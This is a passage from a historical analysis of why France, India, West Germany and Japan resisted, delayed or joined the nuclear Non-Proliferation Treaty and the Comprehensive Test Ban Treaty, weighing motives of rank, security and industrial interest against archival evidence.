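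Soutou gives the weapons programme more weight, naming de Gaulle's effort to build a nuclear force as the main reason for refusing both treaties. The NPT's text and timing give this view some support. Its preamble recalls the aim of ending all nuclear tests, and Article VI promises disarmament talks. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, less than two months after the treaty opened for signature, and a government at that stage might have avoided even a vague promise. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same wording and went on testing for more than twenty years. Perrin, who knew what the French programme still needed, did not list this promise among the dangers of signing. Soutou also gives two reasons unrelated to losing weapons: de Gaulle could not accept a treaty that made states legally unequal, and he thought such a treaty unrealistic because in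 the long run nobody could stop a determined country from getting the bomb.

American diplomats heard an explanation closer to the Foreign Ministry's. According to NonPro Archive's *Page 92 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), a French official named Jurgensen told them that the principal objection was de Gaulle's obsession with avoiding another "Yalta". At the 1945 Yalta conference, as many in France saw it, the great powers had settled Europe's future without them. This is an archive's summary of an American report of one official's view of his president, so it is weak evidence alone. But it agrees with the April note's complaint about "dual control", and Jurgensen had little reason to invent a motive that made his president look obsessive.

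France also lost little by refusing, because it would benefit if other states joined. Perrin wrote in a memorandum that every new nuclear power would reduce the prestige France had gained from its bomb. He worried most about West Germany, whose armament would end French political dominance among the six members of the European Community and might even start a war. Washington seems to have suspected that France secretly welcomed the treaty for this reason. Soutou disagrees. De Gaulle often said that West Germany could build a bomb if it chose, with or without the treaty, and he saw West Germany's decision to accept the NPT as a setback for his plan for a European defence independent of Washington. Perrin's memorandum shows that a senior official saw the benefit, but not that de Gaulle was counting on it.

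### Why France joined

France kept to this position for 23 years, under four presidents. On 3 June 1991, President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the treaty as part of a plan for worldwide arms control. The treaty had not changed, and it still required almost nothing of France. *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted Claire Tréan of *Le Monde* as writing, "This will put no new constraint on France." She thought Paris wanted to make its statements on disarmament more credible.

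Many accounts connect the decision with the Gulf War, which had ended in February. Montbrial (2018), in *La politique étrangère de François Mitterrand*, says that France had always refused the treaty as discriminatory and that Mitterrand changed course following the war. The CEA calls the war a turning point because inspections then proved that Iraq had evaded the NPT while a member. The war could have influenced Mitterrand, but the inspections that exposed the scale of Iraq's secret programme began in late June, after his announcement. Cabanel argued in the Senate report that, although the treaty had failed in Iraq, it remained the only legal instrument available and worked better the more states belonged to it.

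The war had also started a diplomatic competition. On 29 May 1991 President Bush proposed arms control for the Middle East alone. French officials told reporters that this was not ambitious enough, and some thought it favoured Israel. Five days later Mitterrand presented a plan covering the whole world and every class of weapon. France could hardly have asked other countries to accept this plan while it remained outside the NPT. *La France contre la bombe* (Mangin 2016), a review of Florent Pouponneau's book on French non-proliferation policy, describes the country's long turn towards non-proliferation as a tactical choice and partly a way of contesting American dominance. If so, France joined the NPT for some of the same reasons that had once kept it out.

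China and South Africa cannot have pushed France into the treaty, because both acted after France announced its decision to join. South Africa joined in July 1991, and China announced its intention in August and completed its accession in March 1992. France's announcement may instead have added to the pressure on China by leaving it the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty. By the time the French parliament voted in 1992, staying out would have left France more isolated than before, but Mitterrand had already decided to join.

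Isolation within Europe is a better explanation. After Spain joined the NPT in 1987, France was the only one of the European Community's twelve members outside the treaty, and by 1991 the twelve were negotiating a common foreign policy. A British record of 8 May 1991, four weeks before France announced that it would join, describes this isolation as a French concern (NonPro Archive, *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95*, 2023). France was still considering whether to join at once or put off the decision until 1994. Most other accounts of French motives date from after the announcement, when officials had a policy to defend. The record does not show why Mitterrand finally decided to join.

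The end of the Cold War was probably the main reason France decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it removed France's objection. In 1968 the French had refused to endorse a world run jointly by Washington and Moscow. By 1991 the Soviet bloc had gone and the Soviet Union was close to collapse. France had already sent an observer to the treaty's review conference in August 1990, before the Gulf War was fought. The war and the European negotiations better explain why France announced its decision in June 1991 rather than a few years later.

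Soutou finds that France supported non-proliferation more strongly as its own weapons advanced, and over the long run this seems right. But having a finished arsenal does not explain when France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had hydrogen bombs and missile submarines by the early 1970s, about twenty years before it joined, even though the treaty set no limit on them.

The government played down the change, saying in its answer to a written question from the deputy Deprez (*Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*) that joining the treaty followed logically from its existing policy. Cabanel called the decision "essentially political" and expected it to have little effect at home. Yost (1994), in *Nuclear Debates in France*, likewise thought it had changed French diplomacy more than French conduct. France did change its conduct in September 1991, when it agreed to make new nuclear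 exports only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. But that was a separate decision, which the treaty as then applied did not require.

France did turn a promise it could withdraw at will into an obligation when it acceded to the treaty on 3 August 1992. In *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992), the US Department of State welcomed a commitment made "in a legally binding manner". France conceded little on disarmament. According to Hansard (1991), a British minister told parliament in June 1991 that France would take part in nuclear disarmament only once the conditions it had set in 1983 were met. The superpowers would first have to cut their arsenals much closer to the size of those held by the other nuclear powers, stop competing in missile defences and reduce the imbalance in conventional forces.

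### Finishing the tests, then signing

A complete test ban would have ended nuclear testing, which France still valued. Until 1992, France had held that it could not stop testing before general and complete disarmament. On 8 April 1992, Mitterrand suspended French tests for the year, and a week later Cabanel's committee met to approve NPT membership. The senators readily accepted the treaty but complained about the suspension. Cabanel wrote that it had bypassed the usual decision-making process, and he doubted that it was compatible with nuclear deterrence.

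French experts wanted time to replace test explosions with simulation, which uses computers, lasers and laboratory experiments to check that warheads still work as they age. According to Yost, a committee of the National Assembly concluded in December 1993 that France needed about twenty more tests, half for new warheads and half to calibrate the simulations. The defence minister, François Léotard, said that matching American simulation would take nine or ten years and that France would not join a test ban before then. American help might have shortened the wait, but many in the French political and technical elite feared that the country would become "Britainised", meaning dependent on American technology. Some suspected that Washington wanted a test ban to hold back everyone else's weapons.

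Mitterrand predicted that none of his successors would dare to offend the whole world by testing again. Jacques Chirac, elected in May 1995, announced a final series within weeks. He planned eight tests and stopped after six, in January 1996, amid protests around the world. He told the French that the series had given them a "lasting, reliable and modern defence". France meanwhile argued in Geneva for a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, while some other states wanted to keep the right to very small ones. It signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in April 1998. By August 1998 it had dismantled its Pacific test site, and the CEA says no other nuclear-weapon state has done the same.

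The explanation that failed for the NPT works well for the CTBT. France refused to give up testing while it needed tests and signed once it could manage without them. The CTBT permits simulation, so by then joining constrained France little. A total ban also prevented other states from using small tests to gain an advantage that France had given up. But whether France had "finished" testing was partly a political judgement. It settled for six tests when a parliamentary committee had called for about twenty, and the CEA, which says the last series was vital, is hardly a neutral source. The number of tests considered enough may have been determined by the protests, or by the promise that France and the other NPT members had made in May 1995 to conclude a test ban by the end of 1996.

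France's language changed along with its position. In 1968 the Foreign Ministry had accused the NPT of legalising discrimination between states. In July 1993 the ministry's disarmament branch wrote in a telegram, which the CEA reproduces, that a test ban would make sense only if it also bound the "threshold" countries, those close to having a bomb, including India. Otherwise, the branch argued, "legitimate nuclear powers" would give up their rights while others carried on in secret.

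## Rank and unequal terms: India, the NPT and the test ban

Indian governments had been objecting to the idea of "legitimate nuclear powers" for 25 years when French diplomats used the phrase in 1993. They called the NPT discriminatory when they refused to sign it in 1968, and they called the test ban unequal when they tried to block it in 1996. These objections may have been sincere, but India also had a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons, and a government that wanted to keep the option of building its own bomb had good reason to talk about fairness instead.

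### How rank can keep a state out

Many international bodies sort their members into ranks. A government that thinks its country belongs in the upper rank may see joining in the lower one as a public demotion, and may refuse a treaty that would otherwise leave the country better off. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* compares such a country to a successful person who wants to join a powerful club. The person may make concessions to get in but expects equal treatment in return, and without it may reject the club or try to change its rules.

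In *Ascending Order*, the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee (2022) develops this idea into a theory of how rising powers treat international institutions. He assumes that rising powers want recognition as equals from the great powers, as well as wealth and security. He tests the theory on the United States and maritime law in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear non-proliferation.

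Whether rising powers cooperate depends on how open and how procedurally fair the institution is. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of its leaders. *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (LSE Review of Books, 2023) describes the Security Council as closed, because it admits no new permanent members, and the International Monetary Fund as more open, because it ties votes to economic weight. Procedural fairness is whether the institution treats the rising power as it treats the great powers.

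The theory predicts that a rising power will cooperate with an institution that is open and fair, even at some material loss, and will protest or undermine one that is neither. If the procedure is fair but the top rank is closed, it will try to widen the criteria for leadership. If the top rank is open but the procedure is unfair, it will try to change how the institution makes decisions.

The NPT recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no later achievement can move a state into the upper rank. The Antarctic Treaty is also unequal, since it reserves decisions for states with a serious research presence there, but a state can earn that position. India sent an expedition and joined in 1983, as Mistry (1998) points out in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Unequal terms alone therefore did not deter India from joining a treaty.

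In a review of Mukherjee's book, Oates (2023) objects that rising powers may want justice as much as status, and that all three of Mukherjee's cases contain complaints about unjust principles. A government that wanted status would presumably be content with promotion to the upper rank, while one that wanted justice would want the ranks abolished. Indian governments asked for decades for the ranks to be abolished, then declared India a nuclear-weapon state in 1998.

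### What India asked for

India was an early supporter of nuclear arms control. Its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing in April 1954, and India signed the partial test ban in 1963, less than a year after its defeat by China. In a paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Indian government welcomed that treaty and called the Geneva disarmament committee the best forum for negotiating general disarmament. India was one of the committee's eight non-aligned members.

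On 10 October 1964, India asked the General Assembly to take up the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb six days later, and many Indians began to call for one of their own. According to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, India then began to ask for more in Geneva. It wanted cuts to the nuclear powers' arsenals, protection for states without the bomb, and safeguards that applied to everyone. In November 1965 the General Assembly accepted five principles proposed by India and the other non-aligned members. One called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and another for the treaty to be a step towards disarmament.

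The American and Soviet drafts did not provide that balance, and they banned peaceful nuclear explosions, which India wanted the right to carry out. Washington offered to provide such explosions as a commercial service, which the Indian delegate, M.A. Husain, called "atomic apartheid".

### The search for a guarantee

In April 1967 the prime minister's secretary, L.K. Jha, visited Moscow, Washington, London and Paris to ask for protection against nuclear attack. In *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, Jha (1967) wrote that India wanted a guarantee against nuclear blackmail as well as attack, from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. The guarantors should act as soon as a threat began to develop, whatever the merits of the dispute, and report to the Security Council afterwards so that no veto could delay them.

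The Soviet government revised its draft declaration to meet some of these points. But the new text said only that the nuclear powers on the Council "will have to act immediately". It contained no direct Soviet promise to do so, and it now mentioned the non-proliferation treaty. The Americans did not want to promise anything that would require new Senate approval. Jha concluded that neither government would accept a legal commitment beyond the UN Charter. He also saw that a promise to protect every non-nuclear state would have to be much vaguer than one to protect India from China.

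Jha was less worried about this than Abba Eban would be a year later. He thought both superpowers would respond as strongly as they could if China attacked India in the near future, "guarantee or no guarantee". The failure of his mission removed one argument for joining the NPT, but his note does not show that a better guarantee would have persuaded India to sign. Only Moscow had pressed him hard about the treaty.

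### The refusal of 1968

By April 1968 India's government had decided not to sign the NPT. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told Canadian diplomats that she saw no advantage for India in the treaty and did not find the security assurances credible, according to *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (U.S. Embassy in New Delhi, 1968). Her officials still had to tell the delegation in New York how to defend the refusal, and some of these officials' top-secret papers are now public.

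India's main public complaint about the NPT was that it did nothing about "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals. Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, advised the government to keep using this argument but to be aware that "our posture over this is purely tactical". Washington and Moscow had told India privately that they had to keep their lead over China, which was in India's interest too. Husain also thought the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable", and he suggested mentioning the one-sided inspections only lightly.

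He also advised the delegation not to overemphasize the Chinese threat. If China seemed to be the main reason for India's refusal, the nuclear powers might try to remove that reason by offering better guarantees, and fear within India might strengthen the demand for a bomb.

A committee of senior officials largely agreed. According to *Telegram from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers'* (1968), the committee decided that India should vote for any amendments that strengthened the disarmament clauses, and then explain that they did "not go far enough". P.N. Haksar, who had succeeded Jha as the prime minister's secretary, put this into the final instructions and added that "it is safe to predict that they will not". In May, Husain told a UN committee that the treaty failed to curb the nuclear powers' weapons development, the argument he had privately called tactical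 a month earlier. India abstained in the General Assembly vote in June.

IDSA concludes that Indian officials used idealistic language to cover the pursuit of national interest. The papers show that India would not have joined even if the other governments had met its stated demands on disarmament. They are weaker evidence that security was the real reason. Husain took the decision as given and did not explain it. His advice about China is consistent with a government hiding its main motive, but also with one that had several motives and did not want to argue about the one the superpowers could most easily answer.

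*Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968) points more towards rank. It begins by recalling that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory", although India had no weapons option at stake in that treaty. Haksar wrote that India had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", although it was neither necessary nor desirable to have them, and that refusing to sign would "symbolize a protest". So officials talked about inequality in secret as well as in public. But Haksar was writing a brief for diplomats and wanted it to be consistent with earlier Indian policy, so it is not simply a private account of his motives. He also named China's hostility as a reason to stay out.

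Argentina had no nuclear-armed neighbour, yet it rejected the NPT in almost the same words as India, as a treaty that divided the world into countries that could do anything and countries with fewer rights. A country could therefore refuse in these terms without facing a threat like China's, although Argentina had its own nuclear work to protect.

Historians have a similar argument about why India developed a nuclear programme. A 2023 roundtable in Passport contrasts Sarkar's view that India was seeking security with Abraham's view that it mainly wanted status. Either way, the programme may not have been a weapons programme when India refused the NPT, in which case India was protecting an option to build weapons that it had not yet decided to use. In a paper for the Wilson Center, Joshi disputes the claim that India had decided on a full nuclear arsenal by 1969. According to an article summarised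 by India's World, India eventually built weapons mainly because of Pakistan's programme, not China's.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called the test peaceful. In 1997 a leading Indian nuclear scientist said that the label had come from politicians. Weiss writes in *India and the NPT* that India's position left it without normal nuclear trade for decades, which slowed its nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries. Other states imposed much of this isolation because of the test, so India's refusal to join a treaty was not the only cause.

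### From sponsor to opponent of the test ban

India's position on the CTBT is harder to explain because it changed during the negotiations. In 1993 India, the United States and more than a hundred other states sponsored the UN resolution calling for a complete test ban. In Geneva in 1994, India's delegates asked for a permanent ban with no exceptions. They wanted the treaty to enter into force once a "reasonable and representative group of countries" had ratified it, including certain "key" ones. Mistry infers that India expected to be one of these key countries. Its delegates did not yet make disarmament a condition.

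India refused to attend, even as an observer, the May 1995 conference that extended the NPT indefinitely. Mistry writes that Indian officials and analysts had misjudged the outcome and were shocked by how easily the decision was made, especially since friendly states such as South Africa had worked for it. China tested a bomb within days, and France soon announced its final series of tests. At the United Nations that October, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said the balance of obligations that India had once hoped for "was never honoured". Arundhati Ghose, who was by then India's negotiator in Geneva, quotes him in *Negotiating the CTBT*.

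India's demands grew quickly. In June 1995 it proposed to ban "subcritical" tests as well, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. By January 1996 India would accept the treaty only if it included a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period. Ghose argued that a ban on explosions alone would move testing into laboratories. She had a point, since France was preparing to do this. A ban that applied equally to everyone would have left the five nuclear powers with data from about 2,000 explosions and India with data from one. But nobody could reliably verify a ban on laboratory work, and in 1993 India had asked for a treaty that could be verified.

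Rohan Mukherjee's theory would explain this change well. The test ban had not become less equal since 1994, but the NPT had been extended indefinitely, so its ranking of states no longer had an end date. The extension also fits a security explanation, however, because it led India to expect that China would keep its weapons permanently.

Indian officials did not give security as the reason for rejecting the test ban until late in the negotiations. In March 1996 the foreign secretary told the Geneva conference that India did not believe nuclear weapons were essential to its security. On 20 June, Ghose told the same conference that countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes and that India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while others refused to give up their weapons. India would not sign the treaty in its existing form. India had held an election in the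 three months between the two statements, while the Chinese and Pakistani programmes had not changed greatly.

### The entry-into-force clause

Until late June 1996, India could have stayed out of the test ban treaty without blocking it. Under the May draft, the treaty would have entered into force once 37 listed states, all hosts to certain monitoring facilities, had ratified it. India was on the list, but on 26 June it withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have removed it from the list and let the treaty go ahead without it. Two days later the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a new draft that instead listed the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear reactors. That list also included India, which could not get off it by withdrawing monitoring stations.

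Britain, Russia and China had insisted that every state able to test must ratify, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Pakistan argued that no state could be expected to accept a ban that its rival had refused. The United States and most other members preferred a more flexible rule, but Washington did not want to reopen an almost finished text.

India said that the clause violated its sovereignty and might be used to justify sanctions. It proposed that any 65 ratifications be enough to bring the treaty into force, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ramaker replied that the clause put no legal obligation on a state that stayed out, and the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, offered a written assurance that the clause did not provide for sanctions. India's foreign minister, Inder Gujral, answered that an American promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty. He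 also complained that the negotiators had changed the supposedly final text in July to satisfy China about inspections, but would not change it for India.

On 16 August India blocked consensus on the test ban text in Geneva. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India, which declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

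The clause helps to explain why India tried to stop the treaty, but it cannot explain why India refused to sign, because India had announced its refusal eight days before the clause appeared. India's delegate at the United Nations said that without the clause India would have stayed out and let the others go ahead, much as it had done with the NPT in 1968. The withdrawal of the monitoring stations makes this believable. Mukherjee's idea of procedural fairness is also more useful for explaining the attempt to stop the treaty than the refusal to sign, since India could point to a concession that a great power had received and it had not.

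### Elections and the timing of the refusal

The lower house of India's parliament debated the treaty on 2 August 1996, and the Speaker said that "the whole nation is of one view on this issue". Most members who spoke raised both rank and security. Rasa Singh Rawat called the treaty a matter of national pride and said India should build a bomb. Ramesh Chennithala called it a "second instalment of NPT" and complained that it ignored India's security. George Fernandes pointed out that President Clinton had reserved the right to resume American tests in the "supreme national interest", and said that "we also have supreme national interests". He then spoke at length about the 300 warheads he believed China had. Chitta Basu said outright that both prestige and security were at stake.

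This debate shows which arguments were popular, but members had little reason to separate one from another. No one taking part had much to gain by defending the treaty. Gujral belonged to a minority coalition that had taken office on 1 June, less than three weeks before India announced that it would not sign.

Mistry thinks domestic politics largely explains the timing of India's decisions. He finds that strong Indian governments accepted nuclear restraint and weak ones rejected it. Nehru was politically secure when he signed the partial test ban, and a Congress government with a majority supported the comprehensive ban (CTBT) in 1994. Indira Gandhi was new and fairly weak when India rejected the NPT, and Gujral's coalition was weaker still when India rejected the CTBT. On this view, India might well have signed the CTBT if the negotiators had finished it a year or two earlier.

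The pattern rests on only five periods, and Mistry has to adjust it for the winter of 1995–96, when a government with a majority hardened its position because an election was coming. Domestic politics also cannot explain why opposing the treaty was popular. Mistry argues that Indians had come to see the nuclear programme as a sign of independence and technical skill, and that the press rarely reported arguments for the NPT. His account therefore depends on something like the status mechanism, working through voters and newspapers as well as diplomats.

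Some of the public objection was probably sincere. In a 1994 poll of the Indian elite, 33 per cent wanted an open nuclear arsenal and 57 per cent wanted to keep the option without using it. Of this larger group, 58 per cent, or about a third of everyone polled, would have given up the option if the nuclear powers had agreed to disarm within a fixed time.

### Testing first, then offering to join

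India also had a simpler reason to avoid a test ban. It might want to test, and signing the treaty would have permanently ruled that out. In December 1995 the *New York Times* reported that India was preparing a test. The government denied it, but Mistry writes that there was some activity at the 1974 test site and that the threat of sanctions helped hold the government back.

The nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had long wanted India to have an open nuclear arsenal, took office in March 1998. India conducted nuclear tests in May, declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, and immediately said it would consider accepting some of the test ban's undertakings. In September, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was ready to conclude talks on joining, so that the treaty could enter into force by September 1999.

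The test ban treaty that India had promised never to sign had not changed when India made its offer. It still had no timetable for disarmament, still allowed laboratory tests, and still contained the clause that India had called a violation of its sovereignty. The offer is therefore the best evidence that India's stated objections were not decisive, and it resembles France's decision to finish testing and then sign. India also had a new reason to be conciliatory, since the tests had brought sanctions. Status could still explain the offer if India believed that testing had raised its rank and allowed it to join as an equal, although the NPT still did not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. India never signed, so the offer shows what the government was willing to say after testing, not what it would finally have accepted.

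### Comparing the treaties India accepted and refused

India accepted other arms control agreements during the same dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for all members equally. India ratified it on 3 September 1996, a week before it voted against the test ban in New York. In June 1997 India declared its chemical weapons activity, as the convention required, even though Pakistan did not ratify until October. Mistry found almost no political opposition to the declaration in India.

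The table shows each treaty's terms and how much joining would limit India's military options. The judgements about those limits are rough and based on what India had or was considering at the time.

| Treaty and date of India's decision | Terms | Military cost to India | What India did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Equal | Very low: it had nothing to test, and underground tests stayed legal | Joined |
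| NPT, 1968 | Unequal, with the upper rank closed | High: the option of a bomb, beside a nuclear-armed China | Refused |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1983 | Unequal, with the upper rank open | None | Joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1996 | Equal | Fairly low: a limited chemical programme | Joined |
| CTBT, 1996 | Equal in its rules, unequal in its effects | High: the chance to develop weapons after a single test | Refused and tried to block |

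The comparison rules out the idea that India objected to arms control in general, or to giving up a weapon before Pakistan did. It cannot show that India refused the two treaties because their terms were unequal, since India also had the most to lose from them. Chemical weapons are far less useful than nuclear ones for deterring China, and they bring no prestige. A better test would be a treaty that required India to give up a lot on equal terms, or one that required it to give up little but put it permanently in a lower rank.

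India came closest to the first of these in 1994, when it supported the CTBT even though the treaty would have barred it from testing. This is some evidence that equal terms mattered, but supporting a treaty during negotiations commits a country to much less than ratifying it does.

The evidence suggests that Indian leaders resented the ranking and that this made refusal popular at home for thirty years. It is much less clear that they would have joined either treaty on equal terms while they still wanted the option of a bomb. Even if the nuclear powers had accepted the same inspections as everyone else in 1968, India would probably have refused.

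India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, so it does not seem to have objected to inspection as such. In 1968 Husain thought one-sided nuclear inspections were hardly worth arguing about. But he noted that Switzerland, West Germany, Spain, Romania and Burma also wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspections, and that part of their concern was commercial.

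## Industrial interest: inspections, trade secrets and exports

West Germany and Japan had more to lose commercially from one-sided inspections than most other governments that complained about them. Both countries hoped to build large nuclear industries, and their main competitors were American, British and French companies that the NPT exempted from inspection. Both governments signed the treaty in the winter of 1969–70, but West Germany did not ratify it until 1975 and Japan until 1976. Both said they were waiting for acceptable inspection rules.

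### How a treaty can threaten an industry

Inspectors who walk through a factory may learn how it works and pass the knowledge to a competitor. Inspections also take time and money, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its foreign rivals don't face them. A regime's rules on what its members may sell can also close export markets.

These problems need different remedies. Stricter confidentiality would reduce the risk of spying, but costs would be equal only if rivals were inspected too. An exporter worried about lost sales will want either the same restrictions for all its competitors or no restrictions at all.

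Industrial objections, like complaints about fairness, can be a cover for keeping a weapons option. If a government joined soon after it got the protection it had asked for, industrial concerns were probably a real obstacle.

### West Germany's conditions

When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it attached a long note and a statement, both of which are reprinted in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). It insisted that inspectors check only nuclear material, and only at "certain strategic points" in its flow through a plant. It also wanted the costs divided fairly, and no peaceful activity forbidden merely because someone alleged that it could help to make a bomb. West Germany would not ratify the treaty until the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had agreed on inspections that met its conditions.

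Euratom already had its own inspectors in West German plants. A second set of inspectors would have duplicated their work, and would have inspected plants in West Germany but not in France, although the two countries shared a common market in nuclear materials. The Soviet Union did not want West Germany to be inspected only by its allies.

Many of the West German conditions concerned security and diplomacy rather than industry. The government wanted confirmation that NATO would go on protecting it, and it declared that signing did not mean recognising East Germany. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an introduction to papers from the West German archives, describes a dispute mostly about security and party politics. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister, was ready to break up the governing alliance over the treaty. He and other opponents feared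 that Moscow would use the treaty's vague wording to challenge the American nuclear weapons based in West Germany. An American diplomat reported in 1967 that not one of the fifty or sixty top politicians and officials supported the treaty.

Harald Müller (2024), in *Germany and the Nonproliferation Treaty*, gives industry more weight. He writes that misgivings in Bonn were strong "notably" because West German plants would face inspections that the nuclear powers' plants would not. But he relies partly on his own experience in German non-proliferation policy and covers these years in a few lines, so the archival papers are better evidence for the period before West Germany signed. The timing also supports them, since no industrial concession produced the signature. Willy Brandt, who thought that refusing would damage his policy of better relations with the East, became chancellor in October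 1969 and signed the next month. When West Germany signed, the American Secretary of State reaffirmed the guarantees to the country, according to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969).

Some West Germans may also have wanted to keep a weapons option. Müller says that the country's elites once expected to get the bomb, and that Bonn made a 1957 agreement with France and Italy for this purpose, but de Gaulle ended it. In 1966 American intelligence estimated that West Germany could make enough material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”*. That estimate doesn't show that West Germany planned to build one. The defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, told American officials in February 1969 that national production was not at issue. He would have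 said this even if it were untrue, but the Wilson Center's account supports him.

### Counting material instead of watching machines

In June 1970 the IAEA opened talks in Vienna on what NPT inspections should involve, and nearly fifty states took part, according to the IAEA. The resulting 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, put the treaty's broad inspection duty into practice but limited what inspectors would normally see.

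The method is a form of bookkeeping. The operator divides a plant into areas and measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. At intervals it also counts the stock inside. The inspectors check these figures and work out whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 20 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 90 and ends with 29. One kilogram is missing, and the inspectors must decide whether measurement error could explain it. They need samples, seals, cameras and access to the points where material passes for this, but they do not usually need to know how the machinery between those points works.

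Under the text published by the IAEA, the state keeps the accounts and the agency verifies them with its own measurements. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies away, and a state can object to a particular inspector. The rules in use before the NPT already required the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets. The new text benefited industry by reducing the number of secrets inspectors would learn.

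Ungerer (1971) wrote in *Safeguards* that the agreement had dispelled the industrial states' fears "to a large extent", though he had some reason to call the talks a success because he had represented West Germany in them. In the same collection, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company was also pleased, but warned that much would depend on detailed arrangements that nobody had yet written.

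Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their findings, partly by observing them at work. The West German parliament voted on ratification ten months later. The government then waited until 2 May 1975 to ratify, on the same day as Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Italy had been slow for procedural reasons, which probably explains most of that wait. So West Germany moved fairly quickly once it had the inspection terms it wanted. This suggests that industry was a cause of the delay after 1969, though not of the earlier refusal to sign.

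Because of these protections for industry, inspectors could check the material a government declared but had little means of finding material it had hidden. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) reports that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, people questioned whether INFCIRC/153 safeguards would have detected misuse of the reactor in time.

### Inspecting the competitors

Better bookkeeping still left some competitors uninspected, so Japan and West Germany wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspections of their civil plants too. The Soviet Union refused, but in December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to voluntarily admit inspectors to all their nuclear activities except those connected with national security.

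Inspecting an American power station does nothing to prevent proliferation, because the United States is allowed to make as many nuclear weapons as it wants. The offers to accept such inspections served to spread the inconvenience. West Germany said when it signed that the offers were of "vital importance" to equal economic opportunity. When it ratified, it added that safeguards must not put its nuclear industry at a disadvantage in international competition.

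West Germany and Japan ratified while both offers were still only promises. Britain's agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. A European Commission document (1979) explains that Britain's rules, though different on paper, should lead to inspections similar to those in other member states. Either West Germany and Japan trusted the promises, or the commercial disadvantage was smaller than they had claimed.

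### Japan: an industry in favour of joining

Japan first sought equality with the nuclear powers. When the United States resisted, Japan asked for the same treatment as Euratom, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012). Japan did well in the negotiations. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's disarmament office claimed in *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969) that the treaty had met all of Japan's demands except equal inspection. The office was reporting on its own diplomacy, but the treaty does contain several things Japan had asked for, including regular review conferences.

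In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan on the same terms as Euratom, provided Japan set up a good enough national accounting system. This met Japan's main industrial demand, but Japan took another two and a half years to ratify.

Politics explains more of the remaining delay. At a summit in 1973, Japanese officials refused to promise NPT ratification in a joint statement with President Nixon. They said the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was divided and that a promise would look like surrender to American pressure, according to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008).

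The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) lists the nuclear industry among the supporters. The industry thought membership would help it get secure fuel supplies and foreign cooperation. The ministry attributed the objection about leaked trade secrets to a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and others. It also listed the objection that Japan would lose its "freehand on nuclear armament".

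An internal Japanese paper of January 1975, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, now in the Wilson Center's collection, answers these critics. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, and contracts since 1971 had allowed the United States to cut off supplies if its treaty obligations required it. Staying out of the treaty therefore put Japan's power stations at risk. The paper calls the "freedom of nuclear armament" unrealistic, and adds that Japan could always leave the treaty if it could not otherwise ensure its security. It also says that good inspection terms would not be enough, because ratification needed a wider political decision.

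The paper shows that some opponents wanted to keep a weapons option, but not how many, because officials wrote it to win an argument. It also shows that trade secrets had become a weak excuse by 1975. Japan had industrial reasons to delay while the inspection rules were unsettled, but once the rules were acceptable, its need for imported fuel gave it an industrial reason to join.

### France's reactors and reprocessing plants

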